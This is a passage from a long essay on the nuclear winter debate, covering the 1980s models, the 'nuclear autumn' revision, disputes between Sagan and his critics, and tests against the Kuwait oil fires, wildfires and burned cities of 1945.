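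The argument also had weak points. A forecast of famine needs assumptions that do not come from a climate model, such as those about trade, rationing and what farmers would plant instead. The SCOPE scientists published extensive data on how crops respond to cold but did not combine them into a central estimate.

### What "nuclear autumn" meant

In 1986 Thompson and Schneider published new results in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had made his case for deep cuts. Their model now included most of what the earlier ones had left out. Including the infrared radiation that smoke traps raised the calculated surface temperature by about 6 °C. Smoke particles also clump together, which lets more sunlight through. Another NCAR study had calculated that a layer of very fine smoke would let through 2 per cent of normal sunlight, whereas the same mass in particles ten times as wide would let through 17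 per cent. Rain also removed some of the smoke, which reduced the cooling further.

Some omissions from the earlier models had reduced the predicted cooling. Adding dust above the smoke deepened the cooling from 32 to 40 °C in one single-column calculation. Thompson and Schneider's model showed a much smaller effect from dust, possibly because they assumed a different amount or height. On balance, the additions to the models made the forecast considerably milder.

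Estimates of smoke were falling as well. At a Pentagon-sponsored conference in February 1986, researchers presented new estimates of the fuel in cities that were as little as a third of earlier ones. Muench and colleagues used smoke totals of 30 and 110 Tg for their planning cases, and thought many investigators would consider even 110 Tg too high for a best guess. TTAPS had used 225 Tg. According to Thompson's 1985 results, cutting the smoke from 180 to 60 Tg would by itself have reduced the July cooling by 9 °C.

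"Nuclear autumn" meant that July temperatures would fall to autumn levels, a much milder cooling than the deep freeze TTAPS had predicted. Thompson and Schneider concluded that human extinction was very unlikely, but they still considered famine from the climatic effects a grave risk, including in countries that took no part in the war.

The letters that followed show how easily readers could take the milder phrase as reassurance. George Rathjens and Ronald Siegel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the work the most impressive modelling they had seen. They thought that even "nuclear fall" might overstate the danger, and that the subject distracted people from the other effects of nuclear war. Thompson and Schneider objected that Rathjens and Siegel had treated a cooling of 3.5 °C between 10 and 30 degrees north as minor, when the model might be wrong and a failure of the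 monsoon there could cause mass starvation. Thompson and Schneider were willing to keep the term "nuclear winter" if it covered darkness, fallout and air pollution as well as cold.

Sagan and Turco also wrote in. Sagan objected that a graph in the article compared the new results with the TTAPS curve for land but left out the TTAPS correction for ocean heat. He also questioned the low height of the smoke and its early removal. Thompson and Schneider replied that the gap would still be large after the correction. Turco did not dispute the new temperatures but argued that a summer only 5 to 10 °C colder would still severely damage agriculture, which was close to Thompson and Schneider's own view.

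Outside the journals, people soon stopped distinguishing a milder forecast from a refuted one. In November 1986 Seitz told readers of the *Wall Street Journal* that nuclear winter had been "laid to rest" alongside the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". The phrase "nuclear autumn" probably made this easier because everyone has lived through autumn, although autumn temperatures in July would kill crops before harvest.

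### The 1990 reappraisal

In 1990 TTAPS reviewed the work since its first paper, again in *Science*. According to Robock and colleagues, the group concluded that a nuclear war could still cause a nuclear winter, and listed open questions about the amount of smoke, its properties and the climate's response. Toon belongs to both groups, so that account is partly his assessment of his own work. Scouras and colleagues, who took no part in the original research, counted 11 comprehensive studies in the eight years after the first TTAPS paper, from the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia. Many predicted milder effects than TTAPS had, but most still predicted serious ones.

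They also describe simulations from the early 1990s that linked the atmosphere to an ocean and covered a longer period. In these simulations, land cooled by 10 to 20 °C on average. Twenty months after the smoke went up, parts of the ocean were still as much as 5 °C colder, sea ice had expanded and the monsoons had collapsed. Many of the studies assumed the quantity and height of the smoke, so their agreement about the climate could not confirm that a war would put that much smoke that high.

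## How critics attacked the uncertainty and the scientists' motives

Within months of the announcement, critics were objecting to the physics, the standard of proof and the people involved, often in the same article. Modellers could check the objections to the physics, and several turned out to be right. But modelling could not settle how certain scientists must be before they call for disarmament, or whether Sagan and his colleagues had reached the conclusion they wanted.

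### Rain, trapped heat and volcanoes

Edward Teller called the projections "premature", according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*, and his colleagues at Livermore thought that Sagan and Ehrlich might be overstating the effects by a factor of two or three. By the early 1990s, modellers' estimates of the cooling had fallen by roughly that much.

Teller's main physical argument concerned water. The atmosphere holds more than 10,000 times as much water as the 225 Tg of smoke in the TTAPS baseline, and evaporation and rain replace it about once a week. He therefore doubted that smoke could stay in the troposphere for weeks or months. The atmospheric physicist S. Fred Singer also expected the smoke to wash out soon, and argued that it might warm the ground by trapping heat. He pressed his doubts in *Nature* in 1984 and in a letter to *Science* in 1985. Howard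 Maccabee, the physician who wrote the *Reason* article, repeated Teller's argument and added others. Later work bore out some of the objections:

| Objection | What later work found |
|---|---|
| The model ignored heat stored in the oceans | True of the main runs, though TTAPS published a correction. Models with an ocean still gave severe cooling |
| Smoke would trap the ground's heat | It does, and including this raised calculated temperatures by about 6 °C, but land still cooled |
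| Rain would soon remove the smoke | In the Los Alamos model, rain removed 40 per cent in six days, but 36 per cent was still aloft on day 40 |
| The smoke would be patchy | True, but patchy smoke still cooled land by 23 °C in July |
| TTAPS assumed too much smoke | Estimates had fallen by 1986, and scientists still disagree |
| Firestorms were unlikely, and wartime plumes stayed below 10 km | Hiroshima had a firestorm, and its smoke reached at least 11.3 km |
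| Tambora put up as much material in 1815 and cooled the hemisphere by less than 1 °C | Volcanic particles mostly scatter sunlight, whereas soot absorbs it |

Maccabee also observed that the world's fires already emit about as much smoke each year as TTAPS assumed, without catastrophe. But TTAPS assumed that all of its smoke would go up together. If ordinary smoke lasts about a week, only a fiftieth of a year's emissions, or some 4 Tg, is in the air at any one time.

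Maccabee had a better argument about how errors combine. He wrote that the climatic effects would hardly be noticeable if there were a tenth as much smoke as TTAPS predicted, and rain and other processes made it a third as opaque. The light equation supports this, since dividing the baseline optical depth of 1.65 by 30 gives 0.055, which lets through 95 per cent of overhead sunlight. But he had chosen a favourable value at each step, much as he accused TTAPS of choosing unfavourable ones. A tenth of the TTAPS smoke is about 22 Tg, less than half the low end of SCOPE's range.

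### Sagan, Teller and the burden of proof

Sagan began his *Foreign Affairs* article with a quotation from Teller, who wrote in 1947 that one could imagine an atomic war that would "endanger the survival of man". He also thanked Teller and more than 30 other people for discussing or reviewing a draft. But in August 1984 Teller argued in *Nature* that the theory, though possible, was too speculative to guide policy. Three weeks later both men testified at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Climatic, biological, and strategic effects of nuclear war* (1984). Sagan replied in *Nature* the following year with "On minimizing the consequences of nuclear war". According to Skeptic magazine, their confrontations created "deep personal animosity".

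Teller and Sagan agreed that the effects were uncertain but disagreed about what followed. Teller thought that anyone who wanted to change nuclear policy because of a new danger first had to show that the danger was real. Sagan seemed to accept a demanding standard too, since the first sentence of his article says that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes. But later in the article he wrote that on a matter this serious "it is wise to contemplate the worst", especially when its probability is not extremely small.

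These two statements are compatible if the first is about what to believe and the second is about what to guard against. A homeowner can buy fire insurance without believing that the house will burn. But Sagan didn't always separate the two. On 29 December 1984 the *New York Times* printed a letter from him under the headline "A Nuclear Theory That Can't Be Tested". The National Research Council had just issued its report, and according to Maccabee, Sagan seized on the findings as an endorsement of TTAPS. Jonathan Katz, a physicist who had sat on the Council's committee, answered a week later that the report had stressed very large uncertainties. He wrote that the problem needed more research and "does not need partisans claiming that it is settled".

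Both men had grounds for their reading. The committee thought severe effects were possible, which supported Sagan's call for precaution, but it would not endorse any specific number, which supported Katz. The same disagreement returned in *The Scientist* in 1989. Thomas Malone wrote that SCOPE's volumes had resolved the scientific issue in 1985, and Robert Erlich replied that it was far from settled because the cooling depended so much on the amount of smoke. Malone had a good case if "the issue" was whether enough smoke could damage the climate and harvests, but Erlich was right that it was still unsettled how severe the effects of a particular war would be.

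Martin traces much of the quarrel to a difference in what each side thought it had to prove. TTAPS and Ehrlich's group concentrated on the worst cases because they set out to show that these might happen. The critics wanted to know the most likely outcome and expected proponents to demonstrate it with high confidence. They could therefore make their case by pointing to gaps in the models, and they rarely built their own.

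Nobody could meet a demand for direct proof. Sagan said people could not verify the consequences of nuclear war by experiment, "at least not more than once". Maccabee suggested working with the Soviet Union to explode a few weapons near a forest or a simulated city. This would have meant setting aside the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. Scientists could then have measured the smoke from one fire, but they would still have had to calculate the global effect.

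Defenders of existing policy also relied on an untestable claim. Weinberger credited deterrence with keeping the peace, but *The atomic origins of climate science* (2017) points out that nobody can prove deterrence works. In *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, Sagan (1986) reminded those who wanted to leave uncertain effects out of policy that military planners were used to preparing for the worst. Smithsonian magazine reports that Teller himself often stretched analyses of the Soviet threat into worst cases to push the government into action. He asked for much stronger evidence about smoke than about Soviet intentions.

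### How far expected harm can justify action

Sagan's case for acting before the science was settled rests on expected harm, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the damage it would do. A one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would kill two billion people amounts to 200 million expected deaths. On this reasoning, waiting for proof means ignoring a large expected loss.

The argument gets harder when the precaution might itself raise the risk of war, as defenders of deterrence feared that deep cuts would. Suppose, for illustration, that a large war would kill 500 million people directly, and that a nuclear winter would kill another two billion. Let *q* be the chance that the war causes one. If deep cuts removed that chance but left the direct toll unchanged, they would save lives on average as long as they did not multiply the risk of war by more than:

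*(500 million + q × 2 billion) ÷ 500 million = 1 + 4q*

If *q* is 50 per cent, the cuts are worth making unless they more than triple the risk of war. At 10 per cent, a 40 per cent increase in the risk would cancel the benefit, and at 1 per cent, a 4 per cent increase would. A smaller arsenal would probably also kill fewer people directly, which is another reason to make the cuts. But nobody could measure *q* or the effect of cuts on the risk of war, so two people could accept the calculation and still recommend opposite policies because they had guessed different values.

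Counting future generations, as Sagan did, makes the problem worse, because even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then justify cuts that nearly doubled the risk of war. Nobody in 1983 could tell a one-in-a-million chance from zero, so the result would depend almost entirely on a number with no evidence behind it. An opponent could also imagine a small chance that weaker deterrence would lead to human extinction. Martin similarly notes that people who stressed uncertainty could say that rash action might also bring catastrophe.

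Expected harm is a much better argument for steps that cost little and can hardly backfire. Research was one such step, and even Maccabee wanted more of it. Another would have been requiring war planners to count the fires their own weapons would start.

### Was nuclear war already bad enough?

Some people accepted that nuclear winter might be real but denied that it mattered. Weinberger's report came close to this position, and Sagan confronted a Pentagon official over the report at a House hearing in March 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, Sagan said that the report would earn a D as a student paper, or perhaps a C minus if he was in a good mood.

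Opponents of nuclear weapons could make the same argument. Martin thought that blast, heat and fallout already justified the most strenuous efforts to avoid war. He considered the controversy over other effects in some ways a diversion, because it encouraged people to assume that the case for disarmament became stronger or weaker with each new temperature estimate. He also noted that most peace activists, and much of the public, had long believed that a nuclear war would kill most or all people.

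This objection is strongest for the superpowers, whose leaders expected to lose their major cities and so already had an overwhelming reason to avoid war. It is weak for countries like India or Brazil, which could have hoped to escape the bombs but not a failed harvest. Even a milder cooling would also matter for particular decisions, such as whether to build shelters stocked for two weeks, and whether a first strike could succeed even if the other side did not retaliate.

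### Publicity and scientific integrity

John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, accepted that the question was important but thought the answer was being publicised too soon. In an editorial of 1 March 1984, "Nuclear winter not yet established", he wanted discussion of some of the consequences to wait until scientists understood the assumptions better. The same issue carried the first NCAR simulation. TTAPS replied that September with "'Nuclear winter' to be taken seriously".

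Maddox was right that TTAPS had not established how much smoke a war would produce. But his remedy, waiting until the uncertainty was gone, had no clear end date. RAND's *Nuclear winter: implications for US and Soviet nuclear strategy* predicted that more research would bring both confirmations and contradictions "without necessarily resolving the issue", and that is roughly what happened. Scientists could have published before the uncertainty was resolved and stated it plainly.

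Some proponents did not state the uncertainty plainly. At the Washington conference, according to Maccabee, Ehrlich said that after a full-scale war "odds are you can kiss the Northern Hemisphere good-bye". He added that nobody needed to wait for more research, because there was "simply no question" that the long-term effects of a nuclear war of any size would be catastrophic. His own paper in *Science* did not make that claim.

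In January 1986 the MIT meteorologist Kerry Emanuel made a more serious charge in *Nature*, that research on nuclear winter was notorious for lacking scientific integrity. Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, repeated the charge that November in the *Wall Street Journal*. He wrote that the scientists had formed "an unholy alliance with Madison Avenue" and had advertised "mere software" as fact. In a longer version for *The National Interest*, he called the TTAPS study "worst-case analysis run amok" and claimed that the scientists had sidestepped peer review.

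The charge about worst cases was largely fair for the 100 Mt scenario and the biologists' 10,000 Mt war. The charge about peer review was weaker. Seitz objected that Sagan had shown the work to a chosen few at the closed meeting of April 1983, but *Science* also reviewed the paper. TTAPS printed enough of its inputs for Levi and Rothman to discover how the group had changed them for the small war. That openness is hard to reconcile with deliberate deception, though it does not excuse Sagan and Ehrlich for presenting the results selectively.

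Seitz supported his case with scornful remarks from eminent physicists, so Martin wrote to ask them whether Seitz had quoted them correctly. Katz confirmed that he had called nuclear winter "humbug". Freeman Dyson did not believe that he had called the study atrocious science, but could not prove that he hadn't. Richard Feynman could not remember whether the quotation was exact. Victor Weisskopf, quoted as calling the science "terrible", thought he might have said "unreliable". He added that nuclear winter was unproved but "rather plausible".

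TTAPS handled the quotations no better. Citing the MIT physicist Kosta Tsipis, Seitz had reported that a Soviet scientist at the 1983 meeting mocked the models as toys. TTAPS replied that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing". But Tsipis remembered a Soviet scientist criticising the one-dimensional model, and thought that Seitz had made this sound like an attack on three-dimensional ones. Tsipis and Sagan agreed to simplify the answer because newspaper readers would struggle with the distinction, and the published letter simplified it further. The group also cited the transcript of the meeting as evidence, although Seitz had complained that Sagan refused to release it.

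Turco attacked Seitz personally, calling him a "stock investment consultant" who had never been the principal author of a peer-reviewed scientific work. Martin found that Seitz held a Harvard appointment, had worked for an investment firm as its director of technology assessment, and had been the principal author of peer-reviewed work. Martin thought the TTAPS scientists attacked Seitz so fiercely because he had challenged their claim to be above politics.

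### Interests and prior commitments

Seitz alleged that the theory arose because disarmament activists wanted to give the moral appeal of Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth* a scientific form. This contradicts how the discovery happened, since Crutzen and Birks came to smoke through their work on ozone. But the peace movement did influence which questions scientists asked. Martin notes that the movement's revival prompted *Ambio*'s special issue, and that the finding that nuclear war could destroy ozone received little publicity in the mid-1970s, when the movement was weak.

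Sagan favoured arms control before he had the nuclear winter result. He helped write the passage on nuclear weapons in President Jimmy Carter's farewell address of January 1981. In the early 1980s, according to Smithsonian magazine, he told colleagues on the Galileo space probe that he would do little for them for a year or so because he was busy "saving the world from nuclear holocaust".

Critics had long-standing commitments as well. Martin found that people on both sides usually took positions consistent with those they had taken in earlier environmental disputes. Ehrlich had warned of disaster in *The Population Bomb*, while Maddox had long attacked environmental prophecies of doom. Singer had made calculations that upset those who thought supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. Maccabee had been president of Doctors for Disaster Preparedness, which promoted civil defence.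 Sagan said nuclear winter made civil defence "a dismal and largely untenable prospect".

None of this shows who was right. Motives matter most where evidence is thin, because a modeller who has to guess how much fuel a city contains can bias the estimate either way without noticing. One safeguard is to see what people with the opposite interest find. Livermore's internal study had found severe cooling, but Michael MacCracken, a scientist there, said in the Retro Report film that the global models produced nothing like Sagan's result. Together, these findings support the mechanism but count against the most extreme temperature predictions.

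The most organised opposition came from supporters of Reagan's missile defence plan. In 1984 a small group of physicists and astronomers founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that backed the plan. Its leader, Robert Jastrow, was a bestselling author who appeared on television. Another founder was the physicist Frederick Seitz, not to be confused with Russell Seitz. The institute pressed news organisations to "balance" criticism of missile defence with favourable views, and later used the same tactics on climate change.

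In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that nuclear winter threatened the missile defence plan, because even a few exploding weapons might ruin the climate. They write, in a passage quoted by Smithsonian magazine, that the plan's supporters "decided to attack the messenger", beginning with Sagan and moving on to science in general. This explains some of the hostility, but the supporters' interest in discrediting nuclear winter was less clear than Oreskes and Conway suggest, since Reagan, Weinberger and *Reason* all used it as an argument for missile defence. The account also doesn't apply to Thompson and Schneider, who lowered the forecast to "nuclear autumn" with a better model.

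Some critics exaggerated the official support for the theory. According to an essay published by the Independent Institute, an American research organisation, the Pentagon paid for reports that accepted nuclear winter "rather uncritically", but Weinberger's own report was quite critical of the theory.

### What advocacy cost Sagan

The public came to associate nuclear winter with Sagan alone, so opinions of him affected opinions of the theory. *National Review* called nuclear winter "a fraud", according to *Skeptic*, and ran a cover story titled "Flat-Earth Sagan Falls off the End of the World". In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), the historian Lawrence Badash writes that the magazine's founder, William F. Buckley Jr., called Sagan so arrogant that people might have confused him with Buckley. Badash adds that Sagan's television manner made many scientists uncomfortable.

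Some scientists also resented Sagan's use of his fame for advocacy. In 1992 members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against electing him. Resentment of his popular work probably contributed, but nobody can say how much of that resentment came from nuclear winter. Sagan called the dispute "perhaps the most controversial scientific debate I've been involved in".

The theory also brought Sagan recognition. The American Physical Society gave TTAPS, Crutzen and Birks its Leo Szilard Award, and Pope John Paul II invited Sagan to discuss the theory. According to Smithsonian magazine, Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. Much of the criticism had concerned a war that nobody could observe, so Sagan's opponents could not show that he was wrong until 1991, when he made a forecast about burning oil wells in Kuwait.

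## Real fires as tests of the theory

Nobody can test nuclear winter as a whole, but some large fires resemble parts of it. Burning oil wells show how much soot a fuel gives off and how much the ground cools under thick smoke. Wildfires show whether sunlight can lift smoke through the stratosphere. Burned cities are the closest match, but nobody measured their smoke at the time.

Nuclear winter requires every step in its causal chain to occur, so an observation that contradicted one step could refute the theory. If sunlight did not lift sooty smoke, for instance, rain would clear most of it within weeks. An observation that confirms a step supports only that step, and only for fires of about the same size. Size matters because the steps affect one another. In the Los Alamos simulations, 170 Tg of soot stayed aloft about ten times as long as 5 Tg. The evidence that AI experiments and incidents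 provide about an AI catastrophe has the same limit.

A test is also more convincing when scientists publish a forecast beforehand, because modellers who already know the result can adjust uncertain inputs until the model fits. Sagan and his colleagues made a forecast beforehand, in January 1991, but it failed.

### Forecasts for the Kuwait oil fires

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and threatened to burn Kuwaiti oil wells if an American-led coalition attacked. On 22 January 1991, as the first wells burned, Sagan appeared on the television programme *Nightline*. He expected effects "very similar" to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, according to Discover (1992). Crops failed in North America and western Europe the year after that eruption, and Sagan said such failures seemed to be "in the cards" for South Asia and perhaps for much of the Northern Hemisphere.

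An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), set out the reasoning. Soot warmed by the sun would rise, which the article called self-lofting, and winds would blow it east across Asia. New smoke would replace what the rain removed, so smoke might cover 20 to 40 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere. One freezing night could destroy the Asian rice crop. The article described this outcome as uncertain but likely enough to affect both sides' war plans, much as Sagan had argued about nuclear winter.

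Turco calculated that smoke might reach the upper troposphere and cool the Middle East by about 3 °C on average. The smoke would be too thin to notice over the rest of the hemisphere. But the summer warmth of the Tibetan plateau drives the Asian monsoon, and cooling the plateau by even a degree or two might stop the rains.

Birks was more explicit about the conditions in *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire* (Roylance, 1991), saying that significant effects would require 300 to 500 burning wells. These would consume 2 million barrels of oil a day and put a million tons of soot (1 Tg) into the air within a month. If they burned for several months, he expected environmental consequences from Iran to India. Roylance also reported that the disruption would be far milder than nuclear winter.

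Singer, who debated Sagan on *Nightline*, expected the smoke to rise only about 900 metres and rain to wash it out within three to five days. Several modelling groups also predicted mild effects. Richard Small, whose work had lowered estimates of rural smoke in a nuclear war, thought most of the smoke would rise about 3 kilometres. British and German teams forecast local cooling and a normal monsoon. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reports that MacCracken, at Livermore, compared the worst plausible cloud to a bad day at Los Angeles airport.

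### What happened to the smoke

The fires were larger than Birks had required. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to 610 wells and other oil installations, and crews put out the last fire on 6 November. In May and June, scientists flew two research aircraft through the smoke. Hobbs and Radke reported the results in 1992 in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
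|---|---|---|
| Soot | 1 Tg a month from 2 million barrels a day (Birks) | 0.1 Tg a month from 4.6 million barrels a day |
| Height of smoke | Upper troposphere (Turco), 3 km (Small) or 0.9 km (Singer) | Mostly about 3 km, never seen above 6 km |
| Local cooling | 3 °C on average over the Middle East (Turco) | 4 °C in Bahrain in May |
| Monsoon | Might fail (Sagan and Turco) | Did not fail |

More than twice as much oil burned each day as Birks had assumed, but it released only a tenth as much soot. His estimate of soot per barrel was therefore more than 20 times too high.

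The smoke did darken the Gulf, and its thickest parts let through only about 10 per cent of the sunlight. Bahrain had its coldest May in 35 years, and temperatures in Kuwait were at times 11 °C below normal. Hobbs and Radke called the effect in parts of the region a small-scale imitation of nuclear winter.

They gave several reasons why the wider world escaped the smoke's effects. The fires were not intense enough to push smoke through the stable layers of air low over the region, which make rising smoke spread sideways. Near noon the sun heated the smoke at a rate of about 25 °C a day, which should have made it buoyant, but observations from the aircraft showed that this heating lifted it only a little. After travelling 1,600 kilometres, the smoke was still below 6 kilometres, less than half the height at which the stratosphere begins there. Salt from underground brine made up about 30 per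 cent of the particles' mass and made some plumes white. Cloud droplets formed easily on the particles, so rain could remove them within days.

Satellite images showed some smoke travelling much further, at times as far as the North Atlantic, according to *Space View of the 1991 Gulf War Kuwaiti Oil Fires* (Torres, Bhartia and Larko, 2014). Smoke was reported as far away as Hawaii, but Hobbs and Radke judged the amounts too small to affect the climate. A slight global effect would have been hard to detect anyway, because the volcano Pinatubo put a large amount of material into the stratosphere in June 1991.

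### Did the failed forecast count against nuclear winter?

The failed forecast damaged the campaign because the public could check it. For seven years Sagan had asked people to trust calculations about a war that nobody could observe. Then he applied the same idea, that sunlight lifts dark smoke, to fires shown on the evening news, and Asia's harvests survived. *Discover* questioned whether anyone should listen when "apocalyptic weathermen" warned of global warming. In 2018 American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* still presented the fires as a test of Sagan's model.

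Turco called comparisons with nuclear winter "irrelevant", because the fires produced less than 1 per cent of the smoke expected from a full-scale nuclear war. He also blamed television, where "all the contingencies get dropped out". Sagan accepted more of the blame. In *The Demon-Haunted World*, he listed the forecast among his mistakes, writing that he "did not sufficiently stress the uncertainty of the calculations".

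Sagan and Turco were also predicting how high the smoke would rise, and they got that wrong, so the fact that it stayed low does not excuse their forecast. The British and German teams came close to the actual outcome, so climate modelling as a whole did better. *Nightline* viewers heard from two scientists at opposite ends of the range of forecasts, and the one who had warned of nuclear winter was much further from the truth.

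The result for nuclear winter itself was mixed. The theory predicts that smoke in the lower troposphere will wash out quickly, and in Kuwait it apparently did. The fires could not show what happens to smoke above the weather, because none rose that high. They also could not show how high smoke would rise from a burning city, because the burning wells were scattered.

The soot measurements were more damaging. In their 1990 review, TTAPS had assumed that burning petroleum turns 3 to 10 per cent of its mass into soot, with an average of 6 per cent, and that petroleum would supply about 34 per cent of the soot in a nuclear war. Hobbs and Radke measured only 0.3 to 0.6 per cent in the merged plumes. Bombed refineries and storage tanks would burn more like pools of oil, and two burning pools in Kuwait gave 1.6 and 2.8 per cent. Applying the average of those two figures to a nuclear war would lower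 the estimated total soot by about a fifth, a modest correction based on only two fires.

The smoke was less black than forecasters had expected from burning oil, but it still absorbed slightly more of the light it intercepted than TTAPS had assumed for smoke from cities, so its colour did not require a similar correction.

### Wildfire smoke in the stratosphere

The Los Alamos group predicted in 1985 that sunlight would lift sooty smoke into the stratosphere. The first clear observation of this came in 2017. On 12 August, heat from wildfires in western North America set off five thunderstorms that carried smoke into the lower stratosphere. Peterson, Campbell and colleagues (2018) found in *Wildfire-driven thunderstorms cause a volcano-like stratospheric injection of smoke* that the mass of smoke was comparable to the mass a moderate volcanic eruption injects.

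Satellites tracked the smoke as it climbed from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. To find out why it rose, Yu, Toon and colleagues, in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (2019), simulated the plume with different amounts of soot. The simulation that best matched the observations had 0.3 Tg of smoke, of which 2 per cent, or 0.006 Tg, was soot. With 1 per cent soot the simulated smoke reached only 18 kilometres, and with 5 per cent it reached 25. Without heating by the soot, the simulated smoke drifted towards the pole and sank out of the stratosphere.

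The team chose the share of soot that best fitted the observed rise, so the match in height alone does not confirm the model. But that share, 2 per cent, agrees with measurements from a separate wildfire in 2013, and with it the model also reproduced how far south the smoke spread. Together with the earlier prediction, these results are good evidence that a small amount of soot can lift a large mass of smoke.

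The smoke's lifetime was about 150 days, shorter than the 250 days the standard model predicted. Yu and colleagues think chemical reactions destroyed some of the organic matter, which made up the other 98 per cent of the smoke. They set the reaction rate to match the observed decay, so this explanation needs a separate test. Toon, a co-author, said in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) that a nuclear winter's cooling might be somewhat shorter than models had predicted.

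It is hard to say how much shorter. The reactions do not destroy soot directly, and smoke from cities should contain a larger share of it. Most nuclear winter studies had left out organic matter, assuming it would disappear quickly, but it lasted for months after the 2017 fires.

Yu's group later estimated that the Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020 put about 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, roughly 2.5 per cent of it soot. Some of this smoke rose to about 35 kilometres. *Smoke-charged vortex doubles hemispheric aerosol in the middle stratosphere* reports that the heated smoke created a rotating mass of air, which held the smoke together and helped lift it. Modellers had not expected the smoke to take this path, though they reproduced it afterwards. Damany-Pearce, Johnson and colleagues (2022) report in *Australian wildfires cause the largest stratospheric warming since Pinatubo*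 that temperatures in the lower stratosphere stayed unusually high for four months. This supports the claim that smoke heats the air around it, though soot may not explain all the heating. Chen (2026) calculated that coatings on soot particles raise stratospheric temperatures by a further 1 to 1.5 °C, which brings models closer to satellite measurements.

Particle size affects how much light smoke blocks. In June 2022 a NASA aircraft flew through five-day-old smoke from a New Mexico wildfire, about 14.5 kilometres up, according to *Wildfire smoke lofted miles high could have an unexpected effect*. Li, Dykema and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced radiative cooling by large aerosol particles from wildfire-driven thunderstorms*, found unusually large particles, 500 to 600 nanometres across, which had grown inside clouds and by sticking together. Compared with the smaller particles in ordinary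 wildfire smoke, they increased the radiation leaving the Earth by 30 to 36 per cent.

These measurements confirm that smoke particles clump quickly at high altitude, as nuclear winter modellers had assumed since the mid-1980s. They do not show whether a war's smoke would cool the surface more or less than models predict. The extra cooling that Li and colleagues calculated comes from radiation escaping to space, whereas nuclear winter depends mainly on soot absorbing sunlight. For very sooty smoke, clumping can reduce surface cooling by letting more sunlight through.

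None of these wildfires tests the first steps of the theory, because forests contain different fuel from cities and thunderstorms had to carry the smoke up to where sunlight could lift it further. The fires also produced far too little soot to test the forecast of severe cooling at the ground.

### Burned cities

Between 3 February and 9 August 1945, American raids burned 461 square kilometres in 69 Japanese cities. Hiroshima and Nagasaki produced less than 5 per cent of the smoke. In *Did Smoke From City Fires in World War II Cause Global Cooling?* (2018), Robock and Zambri looked in weather records for cooling caused by the smoke.

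Robock and Zambri estimated the soot by multiplying five factors, much like those used to estimate soot from a nuclear war. They arrived at about 0.5 Tg, which they called "extremely uncertain". In earlier simulations, this much soot cooled the world by about 0.1 °C.

This estimate doesn't follow from the paper's own figures. The paper gives 1.6 kilograms of fuel per square metre, with 1.6 per cent of it becoming soot, 80 per cent of the soot left after rain and half of the remainder reaching the stratosphere. Multiplied by the burned area, those values give about 0.005 Tg, a hundredth of the stated 0.5 Tg. A result of 0.5 Tg would require about 170 kilograms of fuel per square metre, more than TTAPS assumed for inner cities. The fuel figure may be a misprint, but even the 30 kilograms that TTAPS assumed for outer cities would give only about 0.09 Tg.

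The weather records are inconclusive. Mountain observatories in Chile and California measured slightly weaker sunlight in 1944 and 1945, but the reduction was about half what 0.5 Tg of soot should have caused. Robock and Zambri concluded that their soot estimate was probably too high. Average temperatures over land fell by about 0.1 °C in 1945, but the drop began early in the year, before the smoke could have caused it, and temperatures naturally vary by about as much from year to year.

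Robock and Zambri could not detect any cooling from the wartime fires. They argue that this does not count against nuclear winter, and they are right, because the expected effect was too small to find. For the same reason, the fires do not support the theory either.

The height of the smoke is also in dispute. Robock and Zambri wrote that they knew of no observations of wartime city fires injecting soot directly into the stratosphere. Five years later, Robock and other colleagues stated as fact that Hiroshima's firestorm had put smoke there, though the *Enola Gay*'s flight log is evidence only that the smoke reached the upper troposphere. Robock and Zambri expected direct injection from fires more than about 8 kilometres across, but the 13 square kilometres that burned at Hiroshima would fit in a circle about 4 kilometres across. Sunlight may have lifted the Hiroshima smoke higher, as it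 lifted wildfire smoke in 2017, but nobody tracked it.

### How far the theory extends beyond the evidence

| Case | Soot (Tg) | Height of smoke | Basis for the soot figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian wildfires, 2017 | 0.006 | 23 km | Model fitted to satellite data |
| Australian wildfires, 2019–20 | About 0.02 | 35 km | Model fitted to satellite data |
| Kuwait, one month of fires | 0.1 | Below 6 km | Aircraft measurements |
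| Japanese cities, 1945 | 0.005 to 0.5 | Unknown | Calculation |
| War between India and Pakistan | 5 | 50 km or more in models | Scenario |
| War between the United States and Russia | 150 | 50 km or more in models | Scenario |

The India–Pakistan case has more than 800 times as much soot as the 2017 smoke that Yu and colleagues used to test their model, and the American–Russian case has 25,000 times as much. Even compared with the Australian fires, the India–Pakistan case has more than 200 times as much soot and the American–Russian case about 7,000 times as much.

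Most of this gap comes from the number of fires. Yu and colleagues note that nuclear winter studies typically assume about 0.05 Tg of soot for each weapon used on a city, roughly eight times the soot from the 2017 wildfires. At that rate, 100 burning cities would produce 5 Tg, and 3,000 weapons would produce 150 Tg if each ignited fuel that hadn't already burned. More soot should absorb more sunlight and rise higher, so the wildfires support the models' prediction that a war's smoke, if it got near the stratosphere, would rise far into it.

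The wildfires cannot support the figure of 0.05 Tg, because it depends on what a modern city contains and how it burns. Kuwait is the one case where scientists could measure soot from a fuel that would burn in a war, and they found less than the models assumed. Researchers have no burning city to measure, so they have turned to simulations of urban fires.

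## Modern models and the dispute over how much smoke would rise

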